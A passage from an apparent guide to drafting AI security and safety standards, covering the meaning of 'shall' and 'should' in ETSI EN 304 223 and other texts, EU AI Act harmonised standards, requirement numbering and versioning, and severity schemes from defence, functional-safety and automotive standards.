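| should | sollte | 宜 (yí) |
| may | darf | 可 (kě) |
| can | kann | 能 (néng) |

German uses "muss" for "shall", although ETSI forbids its English cognate, "must". "Darf" means "may", but "darf nicht" means "shall not", so translating the 2018 version of "may not" word for word would have turned a permission into a prohibition. For French, the Directives bar "devrait", the obvious word for "should", from recommendations, and warn that "pouvoir" can mean either "may" or "can".

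Translating a Chinese standard into English can turn a requirement into advice. Drafters reserve 应 for requirements and use the formal 宜 for recommendations, but in everyday Chinese 应 covers both "shall" and "should". A translator who doesn't know the convention can easily write "should" throughout, which in GB/T 45654-2025 would make the pass rates look optional. The IETF key words lose more of their meaning when translated into Chinese. An unofficial Chinese version of Leiba reduces the eleven key words to nine and states that they have their special meaning only in capital letters, which Chinese doesn't have.

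An assessor who works from a translation should therefore check the verb in the original before recording a nonconformity.

### Counting the verbs in EN 304 223

Of ETSI's 72 provisions, 45 contain only requirements, 23 contain only recommendations, and four (5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-2 and 5.2.4-1) contain both. The proportions vary widely between principles.

| Principle | Only "shall" | Only "should" | Both |
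|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness of threats | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Design for security | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Threats and risk management | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Human responsibility | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5. Assets | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Infrastructure | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Supply chain | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Documentation | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 9. Testing and evaluation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 10. Communication with users | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 11. Updates and patches | 2 | 2 | 0 |
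| 12. Monitoring behaviour | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 13. Disposal | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **45** | **23** | **4** |

ETSI was firmest about what security specialists already knew how to do. Principles 5, 6 and 7 cover assets, infrastructure and the supply chain, which any security team would recognise from ordinary software, and 17 of their 19 provisions are requirements. Principles 4, 9 and 12 cover human oversight, testing and the monitoring of a system's behaviour, where AI differs most from other software, and 11 of their 15 provisions are only recommendations.

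For a buyer, a certificate of conformity with EN 304 223 would be decent evidence that a chatbot supplier keeps an inventory of its models and controls access to them. It would be much weaker evidence that anyone monitors what the chatbot does. Under Principle 12, operators "shall log system and user actions" but only "should analyse their logs", so an operator can conform without anyone reading the logs.

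The count doesn't show why the committee chose each verb. Four of the five provisions on human responsibility are recommendations. The members may have thought oversight unimportant, disagreed on how to do it, or expected other rules to deal with it. One clue is that some respondents to the British consultation had found the draft of Principle 4 too burdensome.

The number of "shall" provisions also doesn't measure how demanding a standard is. The requirement for "proportionate protections" around confidential model weights is far less demanding than the recommendation to record the web address and collection date of public training data. Drafters can also change the total without changing anyone's duties, so a comparison of two standards by their share of "shall" provisions partly reflects how each is numbered. For example, Provision 5.2.2-3, on development environments, has three "shall"s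 under one number, and if ETSI split it into three, the standard would appear to gain two requirements.

A count like this also depends on the drafters following the rules, and here they slipped twice. In a note under Principle 10, testing before deployment "is to be considered" alongside the requirements. ISO's tables accept "is to" as a substitute for "shall", but notes in EN 304 223 are informative, so the phrase looks like a requirement without being binding. Under provision 5.2.4-3, developers "can" show operators their log of prompt changes. Strictly, "can" means that they are able to do so. ETSI presumably meant "may", which appears in none of the 72 provisions.

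### When to write "shall"

ISO/IEC explain what the verbs mean but give little help with choosing between them. Bradner goes further and says that authors should use the strong words sparingly, where systems could not otherwise work together or where some behaviour could cause harm. For AI safety the second reason matters more. A drafter can turn it into four questions, in this order:

1. **Would the harm become more likely if a company skipped this?** If it wouldn't, the statement belongs in a guide.
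2. **Can an assessor verify it?** ISO/IEC allow only requirements that someone can verify objectively, and ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". If the wording fails, the drafter should rewrite it. Changing "shall" to "should" leaves it just as vague.
3. **Can everyone in scope do it?** If only some can, the drafter should keep "shall" and add a condition, such as "Where the operator employs reviewers".
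4. **Is there a good reason to do something else?** If several methods work equally well, the standard can require the result and use "may" for the methods. If one method looks best but the evidence is thin, "should" is right.

A statement needs "shall" if it passes the first three tests and has no reasonable alternative. By that rule, ETSI should have used "shall" for log analysis in provision 5.4.2-2. Logs don't help stop an attack if nobody reads them, every operator can read its own logs, and an assessor can ask for the results. Provision 5.1.4-5, on telling users which uses of a system are prohibited, should also be a requirement, since it takes very little effort and anyone can check it.

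Other recommendations are rightly worded with "should". Provision 5.4.2-3 advises developers and operators to monitor the internal states of their systems where this would help them deal with security threats. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret those states, and many operators can't see them because they reach a model only through its maker's interface. The right verb is less clear for provision 5.2.5-2.1, which advises using independent security testers. A small firm may not be able to afford them, but that doesn't excuse a developer whose model runs in hospitals. A standard with system tiers could recommend independent testers for the first and require them for the second.

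KANBrief would take recommendations out of standards altogether. It argues that a standard exists to state unambiguously what users have to do, so a committee should require what is necessary and usually leave out the rest. That approach might suit standards for I-beams and safety helmets, but AI methods change faster than standards do. A committee that could write only "shall" would have to choose between requiring everyone to use an unproven method and leaving it out. Still, KANBrief is right that committees are tempted to use "should" to end an argument, since those who wanted the provision get to keep it and those who opposed it can ignore it. A committee that does this ought at least to record the disagreement and return to it in the next edition.

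### What happens to an unmet "should"

If the chatbot company has logs but never analyses them, the assessor's response depends on the rules of the assessment, with broadly three possibilities.

Assessors usually ignore an unmet recommendation. If a standard says that a company should read its logs and the company doesn't, the assessor may mention this in passing but has to pass the company. This is simple and fair, because the company knew in advance which provisions would count, but it also means that recommendations have no effect on a company that doesn't care about them. KANBrief warns that after an accident, a judge or a business partner may decide that such a company knew of the advice and should have followed it. A certificate would not necessarily help a company that had disregarded a recommendation that would have prevented the harm.

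The assessor can instead ask for an explanation when an organisation does not follow a recommendation. Bradner expects people to weigh the consequences before they depart from a SHOULD, but he doesn't ask them to write anything down. UL 4600 calls for a reason when users depart from its middle grades of obligation. ETSI's standard for internet-connected consumer devices, EN 303 645, similarly requires manufacturers to record a justification for each recommendation they don't fulfil. ETSI did not carry this rule over to EN 304 223, which is a serious omission because a third of that standard's provisions are only recommendations. One added sentence would fix it: "For each recommendation that it does not follow, the organisation shall record the reason."

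The company could write "not a priority" against all 23, but an assessor could then quote that answer to the company's customers. A developer with a real reason could record it. These records would also help the committee, because a recommendation probably needs rewriting if most developers give the same good reason for not following it.

Scoring is the third possibility, and it appeals to buyers because it lets them rank suppliers. Its weakness is that a supplier can make up for a missing safeguard with points for unrelated ones. A supplier that followed 19 of ETSI's 23 recommendations would score a respectable 83%, but the four it skipped could be all the ones on human responsibility. Buyers who use scores should therefore decide beforehand which recommendations are essential and make those a condition of the contract.

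The best default is for the developer to write a few lines of explanation for each recommendation. This gives the assessor something to question without turning advice into an obligation.

### Texts that use other forms

Some of the most widely used AI documents avoid "shall" and "should" in their main provisions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* as a list of outcomes. The outcome on oversight, MAP 3.5, begins "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented". It reads like a description of a well-run organisation, and organisations using the framework compare themselves with that description.

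This form suits a voluntary framework for companies of every size, since each can decide which outcomes matter to it and how to reach them. It is harder to assess against because it names no responsible party and has no verb to separate essential outcomes from merely desirable ones. A drafter who wants to reuse MAP 3.5 in a standard has to add the party and the verb: "The operator shall define, assess and document its processes for human oversight."

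The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is for companies that make models such as those behind chatbots. It consists of commitments, which are broad, and measures, which spell out how to carry them out. The commitments have the form "Signatories commit to", and the measures mostly say that signatories "will" do something. IEEE would not accept "will" here, because it could be read as either a promise or a prediction. It causes little confusion in the code, where the subject of the sentence is a company that has signed. The form would not work in an ordinary standard, because its users don't sign it.

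Australia's Digital Transformation Agency used labels in its *AI technical standard* for government agencies, also from July 2025. The standard is divided into statements, and each statement has criteria marked "required" or "recommended". The criteria themselves are worded as instructions. Readers can see which ones are compulsory without knowing any convention about verbs, and a translator is unlikely to get the label wrong. Software can also filter criteria by label more reliably than by searching for "shall".

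However, the label has to stay with the text. ISO/IEC accept the imperative for requirements in procedures and test methods ("Switch on the recorder"). If someone copies a recommended Australian criterion into a contract without its label, it reads as an order. The safest design puts "shall" or "should" in the sentence and a matching label beside it. An editor can then catch mistakes by looking for verbs and labels that don't match.

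### When a "shall" becomes a legal duty

A standard on its own doesn't oblige anyone to follow it, even where it says "shall". The ISO/IEC Directives state that the obligation comes from elsewhere, such as a law or a contract that refers to the standard. A chatbot company can ignore every "shall" in EN 304 223 as long as it doesn't claim to conform. Once it signs a contract with a bank that demands conformity, it owes it to the bank to meet each one. The contract can also make recommendations binding between the two companies, for example by stating that the supplier will treat those in Principle 4 as requirements.

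Laws and regulators can give force to documents written to be voluntary. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence in some cases if they discover a violation themselves and substantially follow NIST's profile for generative AI or a comparable framework. NIST's outcomes don't use "shall", but a company in Texas may have a strong legal reason to meet them. The "T" in GB/T 45654 marks it as a recommended national standard, but regulators use it when they review filings from generative AI services in China.

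Legislators also have their own verb conventions. *Where can I find guidance on the use of ‘shall’, ‘must’, ‘should’*, a help page from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), refers readers to the EU's style guides, which set different verb conventions for the binding articles of a law and the rest of its text. In the articles of the AI Act, "shall" imposes a legal duty. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, "should" is the normal verb. A drafter who reads "should" in a recital as a recommendation may miss that an article makes the same thing a duty.

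### Harmonised standards and the AI Act

In the EU, a standard's "shall" is most closely tied to the law in harmonised standards. *Writing Good Standards* (2014) quotes the EU's legal definition of a harmonised standard, which is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request to help apply EU legislation. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that conforms to it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Authorities can still show that it doesn't, and a company can always ignore the standard and show compliance another way. But most companies will prefer to follow the standard, so its requirements come close to being law in practice.

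Under ETSI's drafting rules, the foreword of a harmonised standard must identify it as one, and the standard must contain all the technical specifications a company needs to demonstrate conformity. Its normative references must normally cite dated editions, so that revising another document doesn't change the requirements. It also needs an annex with a table that matches its normative clauses to the law's requirements. CEN and CENELEC usually call this Annex ZA.

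The table shows an assessor which legal requirements the presumption covers and which clauses a company can't skip without weakening its legal position. If a requirement is missing from the table, the company has to prove by other means that it meets it. The table also makes the choice of verb matter more. If a drafter covered a legal duty only with a "should", a company could conform to the standard without fulfilling that duty, and the presumption would still protect it.

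EN 304 223 is a European standard but not a harmonised one. Its foreword does not state that it is harmonised and it has no annex, so meeting it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. This is easy to miss because the titles of both kinds of standard begin with "EN".

The standards meant to have this effect are late. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI have to run. Others cover risk management, data, bias, cyber security, accuracy, logging and human oversight. As of December 2026 the joint committee is still working on the set, so providers can't rely on cited standards for all of the Act's high-risk requirements.

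Because of the delay, EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

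Providers of general-purpose models can use the code of practice to show that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard is available. But the code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory has less protection than a company that conforms to a cited standard.

A standard can recommend what a law requires, as with human oversight. Under ETSI's Provision 5.1.4-1, developers and operators "should" build in the capability for it. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, high-risk systems "shall" be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. A chatbot that ranks complaints about late parcels is unlikely to count as high-risk, so its maker can treat ETSI's provision as advice. But the Act's high-risk list includes systems that classify emergency calls. If the same company sells its ranking model to an ambulance service for that purpose, it could leave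 out human oversight and still conform to EN 304 223, but it would be breaking the law once the high-risk duties apply.

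## Numbering requirements so that citations stay valid

The ambulance service could close that gap with a contract that makes Provision 5.1.4-1 binding on the chatbot company. But the clause would work only as long as "5.1.4-1" referred to the same text. If a later edition put a new provision at the top of Principle 4, the human oversight provision would become 5.1.4-2, and the contract would oblige the company to do something else. Certificates, test reports and other standards also cite provisions by number, and people rarely go back to correct those citations.

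Five kinds of revision can disrupt an identifier. The effect depends on whether the identifier shows a requirement's position or is just the next number in a series.

| Revision | Identifier shows position | Identifier is a serial code |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a requirement | Later numbers move up | The new one takes the next free code and appears out of order |
| Split one into two | Later numbers move up, or the halves become sub-numbers | Both halves take new codes |
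| Merge two into one | Later numbers move down, or a gap remains | At least one code goes out of use |
| Withdraw one | Later numbers move down, or a gap remains | One code goes out of use |
| Reorder | Every requirement that moves gets a new number | No code changes |

Giving an existing number to a different requirement is more dangerous than removing the number, because readers who follow an old citation find the wrong requirement with no sign of an error. If the number no longer exists, they can at least see that something is wrong.

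### Positions, names and serial codes

EN 304 223 numbers each provision by its position in the document. In 5.1.2-5.1, the first 5 is the clause containing all the provisions, 5.1 is secure design, 5.1.2 is Principle 2, and "-5.1" is the first sub-provision of the fifth provision. A reader can find it without an index. But the number also implies that the sub-provision is related to its parent, and here the two are barely related. Provision 5.1.2-5 has data custodians check that a system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data, while 5.1.2-5.1 recommends encouraging employees to report security risks. The sub-provision would fit better under Principle 1, on awareness, but ETSI can't move it there without changing its number.

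Of the 72 provisions, 21 are sub-provisions, and some make no sense alone. Provision 5.2.3-2.1 begins "In this case". Provision 5.2.3-2.2 tells operators to share "this documentation" with users, which could mean the written justification in 5.2.3-2 or the risk assessment in 5.2.3-2.1.

Citations to a requirement's name stay valid when the requirements are reordered. OWASP's *General controls*, part of its online AI Exchange, cites a control as #CHECKCOMPLIANCE. The tag also shows what the control is about, but it becomes misleading if the control's subject changes.

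AIUC-1 identifies each requirement by a letter for the subject and a three-digit serial number, as in A008. The leading zeros keep codes in order when software sorts them as text, whereas AISVS's chapter C10 would come before C2. But the letter ties each requirement to a category. A008, on leaked credentials, is under A for data and privacy, but could equally have gone under B for security.

Serial codes make a standard look untidy after a few years, and readers need an index. These drawbacks are worth accepting in a standard that changes every quarter. If a standard changes every five years, position numbers are acceptable as long as the committee adds new provisions at the end of each group.

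### Version numbers in AISVS

OWASP's AISVS 1.0 groups its 191 requirements into 12 chapters, and each identifier gives the chapter, section and requirement. For example, C9.4.3 is the third requirement in the section on agent identity, within the chapter on AI agents. Because identifiers "may change between versions", OWASP prefers that other documents, reports and tools include the version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, always with a lower-case v.

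Under OWASP's rule, readers should assume that an identifier without a version refers to the latest text. If an auditor writes only "C9.4.3" in a 2026 report, a reader in 2028 who follows this rule will look up whichever requirement has that number by then. It may be a different requirement, since OWASP renumbered most of its older standard for web applications, the model for AISVS, in 2025.

OWASP has three sizes of change:

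- A **major** version, such as v2.0, changes chapters or sections.
- A **minor** version, such as v1.01, adds, removes or materially edits requirements within the existing structure.
- A **patch** is a fix that gets no version number of its own.

"Minor" therefore describes a new version's effect on the table of contents. A minor version could make a requirement much stricter, so a company that met v1.0 can't assume it meets v1.01. The number 1.01 is also a little risky, because much software treats it as the same version as 1.1.

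Each stable release has its own folder in OWASP's public repository. OWASP locks the folder on release and does all further work in a new one, currently called 1.01-dev. Keeping the old text available matters as much as numbering the version, because a version number is no use to a reader who can't find the text. It is unclear how OWASP handles patches, since it must either change a locked text or leave the mistakes in v1.0. If it changes the text, two copies of v1.0 could differ, and even restoring a missing "not" would reverse a requirement. An auditor who needs certainty can keep a copy of the text used.

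### AIUC-1 and certificates from earlier quarters

AIUC updates AIUC-1 about once a quarter, so weaknesses in its numbering show up sooner. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system) in July 2026, comes with the full list of requirements in the 15 July release. The list has 53 codes, two of them marked "[Retired]". In the first quarter of 2026, AIUC merged E007 (documenting the approval of system changes) into E004, and E014 (sharing transparency reports) into E017. It kept both old codes in the list, each with a pointer to the new one, so someone who finds E007 in an old audit report can trace it to E004.

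Two of the 51 active codes are probably newer than the merger. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a catalogue entry for the version labelled 2026-01, counts 49 controls. The likely additions are A008 and B010 (on secure patterns in AI-written code), which have the highest numbers in their groups. Of the five controls under A008, AIUC lists three as "shoulds": detecting credentials in what users type, keeping them out of generated code, and storing them securely. The other two, warning users and removing credentials from logs, are "mays".

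AIUC handled the retired codes well, but the surviving ones are a problem. E004 now covers deciding which changes need approval, naming a person accountable for each, and documenting the approval. The documentation requirement appears to have come from E007. Suppose a company passed E004 and failed E007 in a 2025 audit. Someone reading the audit report against the current list would conclude from the E004 pass that the company documented its approvals. AIUC could have prevented this by retiring both codes and giving the merged requirement a new one.

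A certificate has the same weakness. One earned before A008 existed shows that the AI agent met the earlier release. It isn't evidence that the agent protects credentials, though a buyer reading the current list could easily assume it is. Since AIUC reassesses companies once a year, a certificate can fall three or four releases behind. It is still evidence for the requirements that haven't changed, as long as the agent hasn't changed much.

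AIUC suggests in its response that a bank's assurance records should identify "the version of the assessment criteria", along with the date and scope of testing. A certificate needs the same information. A buyer can use the release date and AIUC's public changelog to see what has changed, and ask the supplier only about those changes.

### Comparing the British and ETSI numbers

All 72 provisions have the same number and wording in ETSI's April 2025 specification and its December 2025 standard, so the guide that ETSI wrote for the April text still matches the standard. But ETSI renumbered the 21 outside publications when it moved them to the informative references. OWASP's AI Exchange went from [7] to [i.11], and [i.7] now refers to a NIST draft.

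ETSI changed every provision number when it turned the British code into its own text. Provision 4.3 of the code became 5.1.4-3, and 5.4 became 5.2.1-4. Because ETSI put all its provisions in clause 5, numbers from Principle 5 of the British code refer to different things in ETSI's text.

| Number | In the British code | In ETSI's texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3.1 | Be able to restore a known good state | Principle 10, communication with users |
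| 5.4 | Protect sensitive data | The secure maintenance phase |
| 5.4.1 | Check and clean data and inputs | Principle 11, updates and patches |
| 5.4.2 | Protect confidential training data and model weights | Principle 12, monitoring behaviour |

A supplier that promises to "meet 5.4.1" could be promising to clean its data or to provide security updates. The customer needs the name of the document to know which.

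Provisions with identical wording can differ in scope when their terms are defined differently. The UK government defined system operators as organisations responsible for deploying AI in their own infrastructure, including contractors who do this for others. ETSI added responsibility for "ongoing maintenance". A contractor who only maintains a chatbot is therefore clearly an operator under ETSI's 5.1.4-3, but arguably not under the identically worded UK provision 4.3. This is another reason to cite the edition, which determines the definitions that apply.

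### Two cross-references that point to the wrong clauses

Provision 5.2.1-4, on protecting sensitive data, refers readers to clause 5.2.3 "for details on securing data", but that clause is about the supply chain, and none of its six provisions deals with securing data. The next provision, 5.2.1-4.1, refers to clause 5.2.2 for provisions on open source, but that clause is about infrastructure and doesn't mention open source.

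ETSI almost certainly swapped the two cross-references. Clause 5.2.2 covers access controls for data and keeps non-public training data inside development environments. Clause 5.2.3 covers the use of poorly documented models and the retesting of released ones, which is at least relevant to open source. The British code had neither cross-reference, so the mistake came in with ETSI's April text. It remained through a three-month approval process and appears in the December standard.

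The harm is limited, because developers have to meet clause 5.2.2 whether or not anything refers them to it. But a developer who followed the reference could prepare the wrong evidence, and an assessor who followed it too might not notice. Software can insert cross-references and update them when numbers change, but someone who knows the subject still has to check that each one leads to the right text.

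### From principle to requirement to test

Traceability means that a reader can follow a requirement back to the harm it addresses and forward to the test that checks it. AIUC gives the example of an AI agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The developer's evidence is the configuration that limits the agent to approved tools (D003.1), the agent's transaction limits (D003.2) and the record of its actions (D003.3). In a separate test, D004.1, an assessor tries to make the agent exceed its authority. If the test fails, a reader can use the codes to find the limits that should have stopped the refund.

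A requirement is easiest to link to its test when the two share a code. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, A&A-05 identifies both a requirement for an audit process and the steps for verifying it, such as checking whether the audit's scope explicitly includes AI. OWASP's wiki gives audit steps and also lists the attacks that each requirement defends against.

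Requirements often lack a link to their source or to a test. EN 304 223 lists its sources by principle, so a reader can see that Principle 4 draws on three publications but can't tell which one led to 5.1.4-3. LatticeFlow's AIUC-1 catalogue has a place for pass-or-fail tests linked to each control, but LatticeFlow hasn't defined any yet. A drafter can find such gaps by listing every requirement without a test and every test without a requirement.

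### Mapping one standard to another

A mapping table lists which provisions of two standards correspond, so that a company can use the same evidence for both. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* compares version 1.0 of the alliance's AI Controls Matrix with AIUC-1. The comment period ended on 28 December 2025. Shortly afterwards, AIUC retired E007 and E014, and the matrix has since moved to version 1.1. The mapping is now out of date for both standards, and its title page gives a version for only one of them.

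The most common mistake in tables that map one standard to another is to present a partial overlap as a match. For example, ETSI's recommended log of prompt changes (5.2.4-3) overlaps with AIUC's E004, which requires documented approval of important changes, including changes to the main prompt. A table would probably put them in the same row, even though a company could log every change without approving any, or approve the important ones without logging the rest. NIST's 2024 guidance on mapping addresses this by labelling each pair as equal, one containing the other, or intersecting.

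Overlaps also can't be chained from one table to the next, because two requirements that each overlap with a third may not overlap with each other. E004 overlaps with 5.2.4-3 on prompts and would overlap with another standard's rule on choosing a model, but a log of prompts is not evidence about model choice.

A row can also point to an optional requirement. For human oversight, AIUC lists C007 (flagging risky outputs for review) and C009 (letting people intervene). Both are optional, as is human approval of sensitive actions (D003.4). AIUC labels C007 and C009 as optional in the table, but someone who copied only the codes could conclude that every certified agent has human oversight.

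### Machine-readable catalogues

Software can do much of this checking if the standard is available as structured data. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a set of formats for catalogues of requirements, assessment plans and assessment results. A catalogue file records its version and gives each requirement its own identifier. NIST publishes its main list of security controls in OSCAL and keeps withdrawn controls in the file. For example, AC-13 has the status "withdrawn" and links to the two controls that replaced it, so a company's software can find every document that still cites AC-13.

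OSCAL identifiers must begin with a letter or an underscore and can't contain an ampersand, so ETSI's 5.1.4-3 would need a prefix and the alliance's A&A-05 would need a new spelling. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, uses codes that would pass. For example, CCC.GenAI.CN01 contains the catalogue, the subject, the type of entry and a serial number. One FINOS table lists CCC.GenAI.CP22 twice, an error a program could catch immediately because no two entries should share a code.

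A program can't judge whether a link makes sense, however. It would accept ETSI's swapped cross-references, because clauses 5.2.2 and 5.2.3 both exist.

### Numbering rules

1. Give each provision a permanent code made of letters, digits and hyphens, with leading zeros. If readers want position numbers, print them separately.
2. Never reuse a code. Leave a withdrawn one in the list with the date and its replacement.
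3. Assign a new code if evidence that passed the old text could fail the new one, or the reverse. Corrections to spelling keep the old code.
4. After a split or a merger, retire all the old codes involved.
5. Put the edition in every citation, certificate and mapping table, and keep old editions available.
6. Write each provision so that it makes sense alone, without "in this case" or "the above requirements".
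7. Publish a list of changes with each release, and have someone open every cross-reference before it goes out.

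## Assigning severity levels

A permanent code identifies a requirement but doesn't show how much it matters, so many standards and audit reports add a "severity level". Readers often misinterpret it because people use the term for four different things.

| Meaning | What it grades | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How bad the outcome of a hazard would be | The US military rates a possible death as "catastrophic" |
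| Requirement weight | How much a requirement counts relative to the others in a standard | UL 4600 has four grades, from "mandatory" to "recommended" |
| System tier | The class of system, which decides how strict its requirements are | The AI Act classes systems that sort emergency calls as high-risk |
| Finding grade | How serious a nonconformity is | An auditor calls one missing log entry "minor" |

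Harm severity, risk tier, requirement weight and finding grade can differ widely within a single case. In the ambulance version of the chatbot company's ranking model, a wrong rating could kill a caller, so the harm severity is at the top of the scale, and the AI Act puts the system in its high-risk tier. But the requirement weight of human oversight in EN 304 223 is low, because Provision 5.1.4-1 is only a recommendation. If the company logs thousands of overrides but fails to log one, the finding grade will probably be low too. A manager who sees "severity: low" in the audit report could think the model's mistakes are harmless.

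The opposite can happen with the original chatbot, which ranks complaints about late parcels. Its mistakes do little harm, but if the company keeps no audit trail for its system prompts, it has failed a "shall" requirement, and an assessor might well grade the failure as major. A report should therefore name the scale ("finding grade: minor") and never print "severity" on its own.

### Severity categories in MIL-STD-882E

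Most methods for grading harm come from fields of engineering where failures kill people. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, has four categories of harm severity:

- **Catastrophic:** a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
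- **Marginal:** an injury that costs someone at least a day's work, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- **Negligible:** anything less.

To classify a hazard, an engineer picks a severity category, estimates how likely the accident is during the life of one item, and looks up the risk level in a matrix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
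|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

There is also an "eliminated" level for hazards that no longer exist. Warnings, training and protective equipment can never move a hazard to this level. AI standards could use the same rule, since telling users to check a chatbot's answers doesn't eliminate the hazard of wrong answers.

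For software, the Department of Defense replaces the probability of failure with a rating of how much control the software has, because nobody can derive that probability from historical data. The ratings run from "autonomous", where nobody has a chance to step in, down to "no safety impact". The control rating and the harm severity together give an index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum analysis and testing.

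If the ambulance model sent out vehicles and nobody could intervene, it would have index 1. The developer would have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. If the model only gave call handlers extra information, and they didn't have to act on it to prevent an accident, the index would be 3 and the developer could skip the analysis of design and code. The rating has to reflect what people actually do, even if that differs from the design documents.

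### Failure targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective functions, such as an emergency stop, working when needed. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a numerical failure target. PR electronics, a maker of industrial electronics, lists them on a poster for engineers.

| Level | Chance of failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
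|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An engineer finds the level by comparing the risk without the protective function to the tolerable risk. Suppose a warehouse robot with no protection would kill someone once in 20 years, and the tolerable rate is once in 100,000 years. The protective function has to cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most once per 5,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

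The next step is to check whether the equipment meets the target. For a simple device, the average chance of failure is roughly the rate of dangerous, unnoticed faults multiplied by half the time between tests, because a fault goes unnoticed for half that time on average. If a sensor develops such faults at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and the company tests it once a year (every 8,760 hours), the result is about 1.75 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,700, which meets the target of 1 in 5,000. If the company tests it only every two years, the result is about 1 in 2,850. That misses the target but is still within the SIL 3 range, so a buyer who checks only for "SIL 3" could end up with too little protection.

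The calculation works for parts that wear out or break at random, but not for design mistakes. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition, states that nobody can in general quantify the probability of failures caused by such mistakes. It lets a company claim the target anyway if the company has met all the standard's requirements, so a SIL for software mostly indicates how carefully people built it.

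### Automotive levels in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, adds a question that the other two methods handle less directly: could the people involved still avoid the accident? Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and shows how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
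- **Controllability** runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A table turns the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. If none of the ratings is zero, adding them gives the same result as the table. A total of 7 is level A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D.

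NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published a worked analysis of automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. In one scenario, the system steers too little on a fast divided highway and the car hits a solid object. The crash could be fatal (S3), and cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions (E4). The driver isn't paying attention and can't take over in time (C3). The three ratings add up to 10, so the hazard is level D.

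If the manufacturer instead assumed that the driver was alert and could easily correct the steering (C1), the total would fall to 8, which is level B, although the crash would be just as deadly. NHTSA points out that a hazard with the highest severity can even be rated level A or below if it is rare or easy to control. A reader who treats an ASIL as a measure of harm severity will therefore underestimate some fatal hazards.

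### Carrying the levels over to AI

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, offers an example scheme with two ratings. One of them, the usage level, shows how the AI could affect a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety system, where it can make automated decisions |
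| A2 | Runs in the safety system but can't make automated decisions, as with some diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety function that can't |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is kept separate, so it can't affect the safety function |

The technology class shows whether engineers know how to make the AI safe enough. For Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. For Class II they are not, but extra methods can make up for what they lack. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk far enough. One product can contain components of different classes. The ordinary software libraries that a neural network uses may be Class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

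In this scheme, Class III is acceptable only at usage level D, which is also the only level where the AI may keep learning after deployment. A language model that sorts emergency calls without human review would be hard to assign to any level, because it makes decisions that affect safety and may well be in Class III.

Neither rating measures how severe the harm could be. A model in a machine that could bruise a finger has the same usage level as one in a machine that could kill, provided both make automated decisions in the safety system. Engineers still need a SIL or a similar rating to show how much risk reduction the function must provide.

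TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can conform to it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. Part 1 will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a development tool, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, on examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

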